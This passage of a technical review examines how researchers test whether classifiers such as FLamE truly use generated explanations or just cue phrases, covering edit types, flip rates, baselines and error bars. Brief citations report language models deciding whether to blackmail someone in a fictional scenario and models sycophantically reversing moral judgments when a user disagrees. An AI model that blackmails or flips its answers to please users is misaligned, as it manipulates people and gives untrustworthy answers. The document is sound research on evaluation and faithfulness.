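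FLamE can therefore predict as accurately as an ordinary classifier without using the explanations, but NILE's Independent version can't. Independent produces one number per explanation, so a label can get a distinct score only through its explanation. FLamE produces a full set of label scores per explanation, because each label also has its own word for the blank. If it doesn't use the explanations, it still has three copies of an ordinary classifier's scores.

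The generating label has another weakness, because the training loss doesn't directly control which explanation gets the highest score. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change that row's softmax probabilities, so the loss stays the same, but the prediction rule compares raw scores between rows. In the second matrix, adding 1 to every score in the neutral row raises its largest score to 4.8 and changes both the prediction and the generating label to neutral. In the first matrix, the same change would alter only the generating label. The prediction is affected only when the rows' highest scores are for different labels.

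*CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines scores in a way that avoids this problem. Its fact-checking system has a language model argue that a claim is true and then that it is false, and a smaller classifier reads the claim with each argument in turn. The system converts each set of the classifier's scores to probabilities, then averages them using learned weights that add up to 1. The argument that the language model judged more convincing always goes first, so its weight can differ from the other's. No single score wins, so there is no generating label, but the classifier could still ignore both arguments and judge the claim alone.

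Zhou and colleagues report how often FLamE's generating label matched its prediction when Davinci wrote the explanations. Over all test items, their figures average about 65% on e-SNLI and 75% on e-HANS. If the rows differed only by random noise, the match rate would be about a third with three labels and a half with two. So the classifier responds systematically to the explanations, though the response could be tiny. Scoring "yes" slightly higher whenever an explanation contains "implies" would produce many matches without changing a prediction.

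In one mismatch, the e-HANS item about the essayist, Davinci put "we do not know" in the entailment explanation instead of the neutral one. FLamE correctly predicted neutral, and its highest score came from the entailment explanation. One would expect this from a classifier that follows the cue phrase, but that explanation was also the better argument for neutral.

### Accuracy with 16 examples per label

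| Classifier | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with PET, no explanations | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned Davinci, no explanations | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| FLamE with Babbage's explanations | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| FLamE with Davinci's explanations | 84.3% | 71.9% |
| FLamE with human explanations | 94.5% | 100% |

With Babbage's explanations, FLamE was slightly less accurate on e-SNLI than the same kind of classifier without explanations, and 6.6 points less accurate on e-HANS. The 17.6-point gain over Babbage in the abstract of *FLamE* is a comparison with Babbage's own predictions. Davinci's explanations added 6 points on e-SNLI but only 1.2 on e-HANS. Zhou and colleagues later prompted a newer version of Davinci with examples but no explanations, and it reached 85.7% on e-HANS, far above FLamE.

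Having an explanation for every label seems to matter on e-SNLI. When Davinci wrote one explanation per item without a target label, FLamE's accuracy was 73.3%, below the classifier with no explanations. In that setup, all the rows of the matrix are identical, so there is no generating label.

The 6-point gain on e-SNLI could come from Davinci's ability to predict the label rather than from the arguments in its explanations. Davinci could label 78.6% of the items correctly by itself, and its explanations may give RoBERTa information about the label it would predict, even if only through their phrasing. Two classifiers that are each right about 78% of the time can be more accurate together if they make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe part of the improvement as knowledge distillation, the transfer of knowledge from a large model to a smaller one.

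The net gains combine corrections with new errors. On e-SNLI, FLamE corrected the no-explanation classifier on 9.1% of items but got another 3.1% wrong that the no-explanation classifier got right. On e-HANS, the figures were 5.2% and 4.0%. Davinci used "not know" correctly in all of the e-HANS items that FLamE corrected, but in only 15% of those with new errors. This is consistent with the classifier relying on the phrase, but the rest of the wording was also better in the corrected items. Their explanations scored 63 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the human explanation, compared with 22 for the items with new errors.

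Zhou and colleagues tuned the choice of training explanations, which had opposite effects on the two datasets. On e-SNLI, FLamE reached 84.3% when trained on human explanations together with Davinci's explanations for every label. With human explanations alone it reached 78.2%, no better than with no explanations. On e-HANS, human explanations alone gave the best result, 71.9%, and adding Davinci's explanations for every label lowered it to 65.7%. So the best e-HANS classifier never trained on an explanation for a wrong label, and "not know" was a perfect shortcut to the label in its training data.

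Human explanations at test time raised accuracy to 94.5% on e-SNLI and 100% on e-HANS. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that explanations contain helpful information and that better methods could extract more of it. But human explanations also reveal the labels. On e-HANS, a program that only checked whether the human explanation contained "not know" would also score 100%. On e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' explanation-only network scored higher than FLamE.

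On e-SNLI, human explanations still help classifiers much more than newer models' explanations do. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiments, human explanations raised the average accuracy of the fine-tuned classifiers by 29 points, 10 to 21 more than generated explanations did. On HealthFC, where the explanations summarise medical evidence, human explanations added only about 3 points and generated ones added slightly more.

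## Editing explanations and what each edit leaves in place

Ideally, an edit would change either an explanation's content or its cue phrase and leave the other alone. Most edits change more than that, or less. The examples below all start from the neutral explanation for the pickup truck item:

"A man can lean over a truck without resting on it, so we do not know whether he is touching it."

### Same-label swap

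A same-label swap might give the truck item another item's neutral explanation, such as "Not every dog is a puppy, and there may be no stick." This is fluent and still sounds neutral, but it isn't about trucks.

The swap also changed the cue phrase, from "we do not know" to "not every". Zhou and colleagues' edit amounts to shuffling the explanations for each label, which keeps the mix of templates across the test set. If 420 of 1,000 neutral explanations contain "we do not know", 420 still do after the shuffle, but they now belong to different items. An item that had the phrase has only about a 42% chance of getting another explanation with it. Kumar and Talukdar instead pick a random replacement for each test item, so the mix may stay only approximately the same.

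Some replacements won't contain the right cue phrase, since about a quarter of Davinci's e-SNLI explanations for false labels lacked the target label's template. A prediction could then change because the cue phrase disappeared, even if the classifier never used the explanation's content.

### Noun/verb replacement

Zhou and colleagues replaced only words with one of four part-of-speech tags: NN (singular noun), NNS (plural noun), NNP (singular proper noun) and VBG (verb form ending in "-ing"). In the truck explanation, those words are "man", "truck", "resting" and "touching". One possible result is "A sailor can lean over a violin without singing on it, so we do not know whether he is painting it."

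The edit keeps the cue phrase, but it also keeps much of the rest of the explanation. "Lean over" still matches the premise, in which a man leans over a truck. Adjectives, numbers, prepositions, pronouns and all other verb forms are unchanged, and the sentence is about the same length. Zhou and colleagues describe everything except nouns and verbs as template, but their edit also leaves most verb forms unchanged.

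An edited explanation can keep a verb that matches the hypothesis, especially in e-HANS, where most verbs are in the past tense. For example, changing "we do not know whether the psychologists ran" to "we do not know whether the bakers ran" leaves "ran", which still matches the hypothesis. If the prediction stays the same, the classifier may have used "not know", the verb, or both.

Sometimes the words an edit leaves in place contain the whole argument. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) quotes a model's explanation that "There are either two women and a man or three women." Replacing the nouns might produce "There are either two boats and a lamp or three rivers," but the mismatch between "two" and "three" would remain.

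The edit can also destroy a cue phrase. The 28 e-SNLI templates that Camburu and colleagues list include "X is a type of Y", "X is a rephrasing of Y" and "cannot X and Y at the same time", and the edit may replace "type", "rephrasing" and "time". It can't replace either word of "not know" in e-HANS, because neither has one of the four tags.

Zhou and colleagues edited only one explanation per item, the one that produced the highest score. They then classified the item in two ways, from the edited explanation alone and from the full set with the others unchanged. The two predictions can differ. In the second score matrix in the previous section, the entailment explanation gave entailment the highest score, 4.6. If the edit lowered that score to 3.0 and left the rest of the row unchanged, the edited explanation alone would still lead to entailment. In the full set, the highest score would now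 be the neutral explanation's 3.8, so the prediction would change to neutral. Because the replacements are random, Zhou and colleagues repeated the edit with five random seeds.

### Erasure

For erasure, Kumar and Talukdar used two measures from earlier work on highlighted words. *Comprehensiveness* is how much worse the classifier does without the explanations, and *sufficiency* is how well it does with the explanations alone.

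Removing the explanations to test comprehensiveness always makes the three label scores tie in NILE's Independent version, whether the classifier normally uses the arguments or only the cue phrases. Removing the premise and hypothesis instead doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because it leaves both the arguments and the cue phrases in place.

Erasure is awkward in FLamE, whose pattern joins the hypothesis to the explanation with "because". Deleting only the explanation would leave a sentence that ends at "because", a form absent from the classifier's training. A tester would also have to delete "because" or insert uninformative filler.

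### Cue edits and paraphrase

The simplest edit deletes the cue phrase. Without its last clause, the truck explanation reads "A man can lean over a truck without resting on it", which is fluent and still makes the argument. Deleting only "not" gives "so we do know whether he is touching it", which reverses the conclusion.

Camburu and colleagues used this second kind of deletion to produce explanations that contradict a model's earlier ones. They removed one "not" or "n't" at a time and never added any, because adding one could make a sentence ungrammatical. They also moved an explanation's key words into another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep." At least one of the two methods worked for all but 2.6% of the SNLI test set. The output is often clumsy. For example, "Dog is a type of animal" became "not all dog are animal" and "dog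 is/are the opposite of animal".

Swapping an explanation's template changes its claim, even when the result is fluent. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) gives the example of "A dog is an animal", which becomes "A dog cannot be an animal". The edit keeps the content words but makes a true statement false. If a classifier then changes its prediction, it may be using "cannot" as a cue for contradiction, or it may be responding to the absurdity of the claim.

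Paraphrasing, by contrast, keeps the claim and changes the wording. The truck explanation could become "Someone who leans over a truck may not be resting on it, so it is unclear whether he is touching it." But "it is unclear" signals the neutral label as plainly as "we do not know." If the prediction stays the same, the classifier may be using the argument, or it may just associate both phrases with neutral. A changed prediction is more informative because it suggests that the classifier depends on the exact wording.

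Paraphrase tests also need a baseline, because predictions can vary without any edit. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They paraphrased the reasoning and made other changes that should not affect the verdict. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random seeds rather than the changes. A fixed classifier normally gives the same scores for the same text, but comparing paraphrases across several training runs requires knowing how much the runs differ on unedited explanations.

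The table summarises what each edit preserves in the explanation.

| Edit | Cue phrase | Rest of the template | Content | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-label swap | Usually a cue for the same label, often a different one | Usually changes | Lost | Preserved |
| Noun/verb replacement | Preserved unless it contains a noun or "-ing" form | Mostly preserved | Partly lost | Mostly preserved |
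| Erasing the explanation | Lost | Lost | Lost | Depends on the input pattern |
| Erasing the item | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Deleting the cue phrase | Lost | Mostly preserved | Preserved if the deletion doesn't reverse the claim | Sometimes broken |
| Moving content to another label's template | Becomes a cue for another label | Lost | Words preserved, claim changed | Often broken |
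| Paraphrase | Often becomes another cue for the same label | Changes | Preserved | Preserved |

### Finding and rewriting the leaking words

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice of which words to edit. It aims to score how much an explanation helps a model predict the answer, apart from any words that leak the answer. Its first two steps amount to a cue edit that needs no list of templates.

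Jiang and colleagues first train a small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. They mostly use FastText, a very simple text classifier, because a model that can't learn to follow reasoning has to rely on shortcuts. They then measure each word's contribution to the predictions with *integrated gradients*. This method moves the input in small steps from a blank to the real text and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way. They average each word's contribution over the dataset and treat every word whose average is above a threshold as leaking the label.

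Next, an infilling model rewrites those words. During training, it receives the correct label, the item and the explanation with the leaking words blanked out, and learns to restore the missing words. After training, it fills the same blanks once for each possible label. Given "so we ___ whether he is touching it", it might write "do not know" for neutral and "can tell" for entailment. It tends to restore words that it can predict from the item regardless of the label, so blanking out a few extra words does little harm.

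Finally, Jiang and colleagues train an evaluator on all the rewritten versions, always with the item's correct label. In the version written for "true", the leaking words point to "true" even when the correct answer is "false", so they are no longer a reliable guide. The loss also includes a penalty:

L(Φ) = Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Lₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the evaluator, Lₑ is its prediction loss on the version written for label e, and w is a number that multiplies its outputs. The penalty is zero only if making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss on any version. This pushes the evaluator towards evidence that works equally well in every version. The constant λ, which Jiang and colleagues set to 10, controls the penalty's strength.

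The score compares this evaluator with a model that reads no explanation, using the original, unrewritten test explanations:

score = average of [ log p(correct label | item, explanation) − log p(correct label | item) ]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.115 means the explanation typically multiplies the probability of the correct label by about 1.12, for example from 50% to 56%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. For example, the human explanation for whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse includes the fact that people can ride horses. They added a sentence stating the answer, such as "The answer is True", and also tried explanations with no useful facts.

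| Explanation | RORA | Without detection, rewriting and the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Human-written facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| Answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without RORA's three steps, adding the answer raised the score from 0.121 to 0.673, equivalent to going from 50% to about 98%. The answer alone scored just as high, so the facts added nothing once the answer was included. With RORA, adding the answer had almost no effect.

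GPT-4's explanations for the same questions scored 0.501 without the steps and 0.283 with them, while the score of the human explanations hardly changed. GPT-4 had received the answer before writing, and the drop suggests that its explanations leaked much of it. RORA and human raters ranked four language models' explanations in the same order, but the correlation between RORA's scores and human ratings on individual explanations was only 0.36.

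When Jiang and colleagues raised λ above 100, scores fell towards zero for all explanations because the evaluator also unlearned useful evidence. The planted sentence is easy to target because its wording never varies. The cue phrases in e-SNLI vary much more, and the small model, like PMI, could mistake a content word for a cue.

RORA's score measures the explanation, using an evaluator that Jiang and colleagues trained for the purpose, so it doesn't show what an existing classifier uses. To find that out, a tester could give the rewritten explanations to that classifier instead of training a new evaluator.

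### Blanks that give the word away

Leaving the leaking words blank is simpler than replacing them, but a reader can often guess what a blank replaced. In "the man ___ touch the truck", the verb form rules out "the man touches the truck" and makes a negation such as "does not" likely. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models could use such traces. The position of the blanks can also reveal the label if the rule for choosing words differs between labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore use one list of leaking words for all labels and fill in the blanks.

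Training the evaluator on original and blanked-out explanations together doesn't help, because the evaluator can use the leaking word when it is visible and the other evidence when it is not. This strategy is the best one for both versions, so the penalty is zero and the evaluator never unlearns the leak. In a rewritten explanation, the leaking word is still visible but may point to the wrong label, so relying on it leads to mistakes.

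### Text unlike the training data

A sentence about a sailor singing on a violin is probably *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the text the classifier saw in training. The usual objection to edits that produce such sentences is that a drop in accuracy could come from either the missing information or the strange text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of the change is clear, since the tester changed only the input. They object instead that the model never learned how to respond to such input, so its response depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If a tester masks the word, the model still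 makes a prediction, but it was never trained on what to predict for a mask.

Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from SNLI items and from sentences in film reviews, using five methods. BERT and RoBERTa stayed most accurate when the method replaced the words with a mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to them. The method closest to a natural edit averaged the predictions over plausible replacement words, and accuracy with it was regularly more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best method. One possible reason is that plausible words have their own meanings and can be evidence for a different label.

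Their solution is to also train the classifier on edited inputs, adding a copy of each training item that keeps its label but only 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test items by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on edited items by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the results of searches for the most important words. On SNLI, a search found small sets of words that alone kept an ordinary BERT as confident as the full item did. For the retrained BERT, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 14 points.

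*F-Fidelity* (2024) takes a similar approach, fine-tuning the model on randomly masked inputs. It masks every class the same way, so the masks carry no information about the label.

Retraining is less suitable for testing explanation-reading classifiers because it produces a different classifier from the one the tester wanted to study. If the new training examples pair scrambled explanations with unchanged labels, they also train the classifier to ignore content, and a test with scrambled explanations would then detect behavior that the retraining had created.

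The other option is to make the edits more natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared ways of editing film-review sentences for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The figures below are for edits to words that one common importance measure picked out.

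| Edit | Gemma fine-tuned for the task | General-purpose Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with a mask symbol | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Delete words | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Fill the gaps with a language model | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Infilling clearly helped the general-purpose model. The fine-tuned model assigned an unusually low probability to almost none of the edits, which is somewhat reassuring for tests of fine-tuned classifiers such as FLamE's. But the BERT and RoBERTa models in Hase and colleagues' experiments were also fine-tuned, and the choice of edit still affected their accuracy, so a model may assign a normal probability to edited text and still respond to it erratically.

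In a same-label swap, each explanation is natural by itself but not in combination with its new item. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that transplanted text can have misleadingly small effects. They inserted sentences into the written reasoning of language models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other contexts changed the blackmail rate much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that same point. The problem may be smaller for classifiers, because a model that is still writing can ignore or correct an odd sentence in what it writes next, and a classifier cannot.

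A tester could still use their method here by having the generator write many neutral explanations for the truck item and keeping those that don't contain "we do not know". These would be cue edits in the generator's own words, although some would probably contain other neutral cues.

### Edits that change the meaning by accident

A random replacement can produce a good argument by chance. Changing one noun in "A dog is an animal" might give "A cat is an animal", which is also true and might suit the item. An infilling model can also write text that doesn't support the intended label.

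In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model succeeds when it rewrites SNLI items to change their label. A separate classifier agreed with the intended label for 75% of the rewrites when they masked 30% of the words, and for 81% when they masked half, but masking more words also moved the rewrites further from the original text. For edits that people made by hand, the classifier agreed 94% of the time. Treviso and colleagues did not try to write neutral items, because they considered that label's meaning too subtle.

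When they discarded every rewrite that their own classifier did not assign to the intended label, agreement with the separate classifier rose to about 97% at both masking levels. In a test of reliance on cue phrases, the filter has to be a different model from the classifier under test. Otherwise the tester would keep only the edits that had the intended effect on that classifier, and the flip rate would be too high.

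People should also check a sample, as they did in *CREST* for 50 rewrites from each of the two datasets. For a cue edit, they should confirm that the new wording no longer points to the old label and that the argument is unchanged. The edited truck explanation, "A man can lean over a truck without resting on it", keeps the same argument, but a reader could still guess that it argues for neutral.

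## Counting changed predictions and changed generating labels

Zhou and colleagues ran the same-label swap and noun/verb replacement on FLamE, using Davinci's explanations. They compared the classifier's predictions and generating labels before and after each edit and reported three rates.

### Three rates from the score matrix

Let ŷ be the prediction and g the generating label before the edit. Noun/verb replacement edits only the explanation for g. The classifier then scores the item again, and f′(y, y′) is its new score for label y given the explanation for target label y′.

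The *edited-only flip rate* is the share of test items for which

argmax over y of f′(y, g) ≠ ŷ

This uses only the row for the edited explanation. The *full-set flip rate* applies FLamE's normal prediction rule to the whole matrix, and is the share of items for which

argmax over y of [ max over y′ of f′(y, y′) ] ≠ ŷ

The *generating-label change rate* is the share for which

argmax over y′ of [ max over y of f′(y, y′) ] ≠ g

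The same-label swap replaces every explanation, so Zhou and colleagues report no edited-only rate for it.

For noun/verb replacement, the edited-only rate best isolates the edit's effect, because the full set still contains one or two unedited explanations. If the edit lowers the scores in row g, an unedited explanation may then produce the highest score and determine the prediction. If that explanation favours the old label, the full-set rate counts no flip, even if the edited explanation alone would have led to a different label.

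The edited-only rate also has an exact baseline of zero. The highest score in the original matrix is in row g and the column for ŷ, so the unedited explanation alone always gives the same prediction as the full set, and dropping the other explanations causes no flips. This assumes that the classifier gives the same scores whenever it reads the same text, which is easy to check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran such a check on several language models before editing their inputs, and none of 1,264 answers changed when the models read the same input again.

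### The truck item after an edit

The two invented matrices from earlier show how the rates can differ. In the first, the classifier ignores the explanations, and the highest score, 4.2, comes from the contradiction explanation. Noun/verb replacement might turn that explanation into "A sailor cannot lean over a violin and touch it at the same river." In the second matrix, the classifier uses the explanations, and the highest score, 4.6, comes from the entailment explanation. The table gives possible scores for the edited row, in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

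| Matrix | Edited row | Edited-only prediction | Full-set prediction | Generating label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the edit | 4.2, 2.0, 0.4 | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |
| First, after the edit | 3.9, 2.1, 0.5 | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Second, before the edit | 4.6, 1.2, 0.3 | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Second, after a mild edit | 4.0, 1.3, 0.4 | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
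| Second, after a stronger edit | 3.0, 1.2, 0.3 | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral |

In the first matrix, a drop of 0.3 changes the generating label, because the entailment explanation's 4.1 becomes the highest score. The prediction stays the same, since every row favours entailment. In the second matrix, a drop of 0.6 changes neither. The generating label can therefore change more easily in a classifier that hardly uses its explanations than in one that depends on them, so a high change rate is not evidence that the explanations matter.

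The stronger edit from the previous section flips only the full-set prediction. An edit can also flip only the prediction made from the edited explanation alone. Suppose the neutral explanation in the second matrix had also favoured entailment, with a score of 3.8, and the edit had left the entailment explanation's row at 1.2, 1.6 and 0.4. The edited explanation alone would now lead to neutral, but the full set would still give entailment.

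### What the edits changed in FLamE

| Dataset | Edit | Edited-only flip rate | Full-set flip rate | Generating-label change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Same-label swap | – | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| e-SNLI | Noun/verb replacement | 4.5% | 4.5% | 45.2% |
| e-HANS | Same-label swap | – | 11.5% | 33.5% |
| e-HANS | Noun/verb replacement | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

Most predictions survived both edits. On e-SNLI, even giving each item explanations written for other items changed only about one prediction in 13.

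Noun/verb replacement on e-SNLI changed the generating label for 45.2% of items but the prediction for only 4.5%. Even if every changed prediction came with a new generating label, at least 40.7% of items (45.2 minus 4.5) got a new generating label but kept their prediction. Zhou and colleagues describe FLamE as abstaining from the edited explanation in those 45.2% of cases. They edited only one explanation per item, so a new generating label means that an unedited explanation produced the highest score. But "abstain" suggests that the classifier rejected the edited text, and as the first matrix shows, a slightly lower score is enough to change the generating label.

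For nearly half of the e-SNLI items, the full-set prediction after noun/verb replacement therefore came from an unedited explanation. The full-set flip rate alone would be weak evidence, but the edited-only rate is also 4.5%, so the unedited explanations cannot be the main reason that so few predictions changed.

On e-HANS, noun/verb replacement always keeps "not know" and flipped no predictions. The swap flipped 11.5%, and it often changes whether an item's explanation has the right cue phrase. In the human ratings, 61% to 77% of Davinci's e-HANS explanations used the correct template. If the overall figure is about 70%, a random swap adds or removes the correct template in roughly 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. The difference between the edits is consistent with the classifier relying on "not know", but the swap also replaces the past-tense verbs that noun/verb replacement keeps.

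Zhou and colleagues write that they shuffled explanations among examples "with the same label", which could mean that the items shared only a target label or that they also shared a correct label. Davinci sometimes used the correct label's cue phrase even when prompted for a different label. If explanations were swapped only between items with the same correct label, they would still carry some information about the right answer, and the flip rate would be lower than under a swap that matched only target labels.

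Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on cue phrases, but the strength of their claim varies. In the introduction, they call the generation of these phrases "the key reason" that imperfect explanations improve accuracy, and in the conclusion they claim to "prove" that the phrases are essential for prediction. In between, they acknowledge that label-specific patterns "may not be the only signal" that the classifier extracts. This more cautious claim fits the results better, especially because a classifier that ignored its explanations would also have low flip rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates on e-HANS to its fixed templates, which make it easier for a model to learn the cue phrase "not know" and rely on it.

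### How often the generating label matches the prediction

The match rates given earlier, about 65% on e-SNLI and 75% on e-HANS, can be computed without editing the explanations. Zhou and colleagues call this measure *label consistency* and report it for four groups of items, based on which of the two classifiers, FLamE and PET without explanations, got the item right: both, only one or the other, or neither.

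| Which classifier was right | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| Only FLamE | 64.8% | 38.5% |
| Only the classifier without explanations | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Neither | 67.5% | 83.8% |

Zhou and colleagues interpret a match as a sign that the explanation written for the predicted label was also the most useful one for predicting it. That doesn't make the explanation good, because a convincing explanation for a wrong label would produce both a match and a mistake. With the groups combined, the labels matched for 64% of the e-SNLI items that FLamE got right and 68% of those it got wrong, compared with 72% and 83% on e-HANS.

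The 38.5% for the e-HANS items that FLamE corrected is an outlier. For most of these items, the highest score came from the explanation for the label that FLamE did *not* predict. Zhou and colleagues interpret such mismatches as cases where Davinci wrote a better explanation when prompted with the wrong label, as it did for the essayist item. The group contains only 5.2% of the test items, so the figure may be imprecise.

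Some generating labels on e-HANS are also arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues print ten e-HANS items from their error analysis, and in three of them Davinci wrote the same explanation, word for word, for both labels. The two rows of the matrix are then identical, and the generating label depends only on how the software breaks ties. All ten items come from the two groups where only one classifier was right, so ties may be rarer in the rest of the test set.

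### What chance alone would produce

An edit that made the generating label completely random would change it two thirds of the time with three equally likely labels and half the time with two. The rates after the same-label swap are lower, at 57.8% and 33.5% respectively.

They may not be as far below chance as they look, because the labels need not be equally likely. Suppose one target label produces the highest score for 60% of e-SNLI items and the other two for 20% each. A random redraw would then change the generating label only

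1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 56%

of the time, slightly less than the observed 57.8%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each label was the generating label, so it is unclear how much of the original ranking survived the swap.

Noun/verb replacement needs a different baseline because it changes only one explanation. The baseline is how often the generating label would change if the edited explanation's new top score were a random draw from the same distribution as the top scores of the item's other explanations. On e-SNLI, the four scores to compare are the edited explanation's old and new scores and the scores of the two untouched explanations. If all orderings are equally likely, the old score is higher than both untouched scores in 1/3 of them, and the old and new scores are both higher than the untouched scores in 1/6. So when the old score is higher than both untouched scores,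 the new score is too half the time, and the generating label changes the other half. For two labels, the same reasoning gives a change rate of 1/3.

The observed 45.2% on e-SNLI is close to that 50%, so the edited explanation still scored highest only slightly more often than it would have with a random score. On e-HANS, 1.5% is far below one third, so replacing the nouns rarely changed which explanation scored highest.

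Accuracy also limits flip rates, because an item that the classifier gets right both before and after the edit cannot have flipped. FLamE was right on 84.3% of e-SNLI items. If it was equally accurate after the edit, at most 2 × 15.7 = 31.4% of predictions could have changed. The limit on e-HANS, where it was 71.9% accurate, is 56.2%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) corrects for a similar limit in tests that reorder the options of multiple-choice questions, dividing each flip rate by the highest rate that the model's accuracy allows. Doing the same here reverses the order of the two datasets, with the swap producing 24% of the possible flips on e-SNLI and 20% on e-HANS. These percentages are approximate because Zhou and colleagues don't give the accuracy after the edits.

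### Random seeds and sampling error

Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the rates varied between their five random seeds. The seeds changed only the edit, while the classifier, its 16 training examples per label and the test items stayed the same. Using five seeds therefore does not make the test set five times as large.

Retraining alone can change many predictions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the model behind FLamE's classifier, five times on each of 13 tasks, changing only the seed. On average, two runs disagreed on about 3% of items on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and on 28% on one version of RTE, an inference task with two labels. Some of the RTE runs probably failed to train properly, since accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 84% on another version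 of the same task. Still, a flip rate of 4.5% is in the range that a new seed alone can produce. FLamE's classifier was fixed, so retraining did not cause its flips, but a second FLamE classifier trained with another seed might have had noticeably different rates.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of test items, and depends on how many there were. Zhou and colleagues give no test size for these rates. If p is the observed rate and n the number of independent items, the standard error is

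SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For a flip rate of 4.5%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points with 100 items and 0.7 points with 1,000. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the rate, but this doesn't work for the 0% on e-HANS, because the standard error is zero and would imply complete certainty however few items there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which also works for rates at or near zero. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for three possible test sizes, the largest of which is about the size of the full e-SNLI test set.

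| Observed flip rate | 100 items | 1,000 items | 9,800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–0.4% | 0–0.04% |
| 4.5% | 1.9–10.5% | 3.4–6.0% | 4.1–4.9% |
| 7.5% | 3.8–14.4% | 6.0–9.3% | 7.0–8.0% |
| 11.5% | 6.6–19.2% | 9.7–13.6% | 10.9–12.1% |

Flip rates on e-SNLI are low at any of these sizes. It is less certain whether the swap flips more predictions than noun/verb replacement, because 4.5% and 7.5% would be hard to tell apart with 100 items.

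The intervals for e-HANS are probably too narrow because its items are not independent. The items come from only 118 patterns, and Zhou and Tan originally tested 300 items per pattern. Items from one pattern differ only in their words, so a classifier is likely to treat them alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error on common language-model tests. In the worst case, all items from a pattern behave identically, and e-HANS is effectively a sample of at most 118. An observed flip rate of 0% would then be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

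### Changes in confidence

A flip rate counts only the items where a different label comes out on top. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that this can get the size of an effect backwards. A rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts as a change, while a rise from 1% to 49% does not. They instead measure the *total variation distance* between the probabilities before and after an edit:

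TVD = ½ Σ |p(y) − p′(y)|

The sum runs over the labels. The distance is 0 if no probability changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before.

In the second matrix, the entailment explanation's scores of 4.6, 1.2 and 0.3 correspond to probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1%. Suppose noun/verb replacement changed the scores to 1.6, 1.4 and 0.5. The probabilities would now be 46%, 38% and 15%, a distance of 0.49. The probability of entailment would have fallen by about half, but the edited-only prediction would still be entailment, so the flip rate would count this item as unaffected.

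Probability shifts matter more when answers rarely flip. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from images and checked whether models' explanations mentioned the missing object. One score counted a failure only when the answer flipped and the explanation left the object out. Because few answers flipped, that score was often close to its maximum for every model. A score based on probability shifts separated the two prompting methods more clearly.

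Zhou and colleagues report no probabilities for the edited explanations, so FLamE's confidence could have fallen substantially on many of the items whose predicted label did not change. The distance would be easy to calculate for the edited-only test, which compares a single row before and after the edit. The full-set prediction is less suitable because it compares raw scores from different rows and has no single set of probabilities.

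An average flip rate can also hide which items changed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often language models reverse a moral judgment when a user disagrees. A mildly worded opposing opinion raised the reversal rate about 40 percentage points more on items where the model's own answers had been divided than on items where they had all agreed. The flips behind FLamE's 4.5% could also be concentrated in uncertain items. If 10% of the items were close calls and 36% of those flipped, while 1% of the others did, the overall rate would be 4.5%. The content would then matter a good deal where the classifier was unsure. Zhou and colleagues could check this by grouping the items by the gap between the two highest label scores before the edit and reporting a flip rate for each group.

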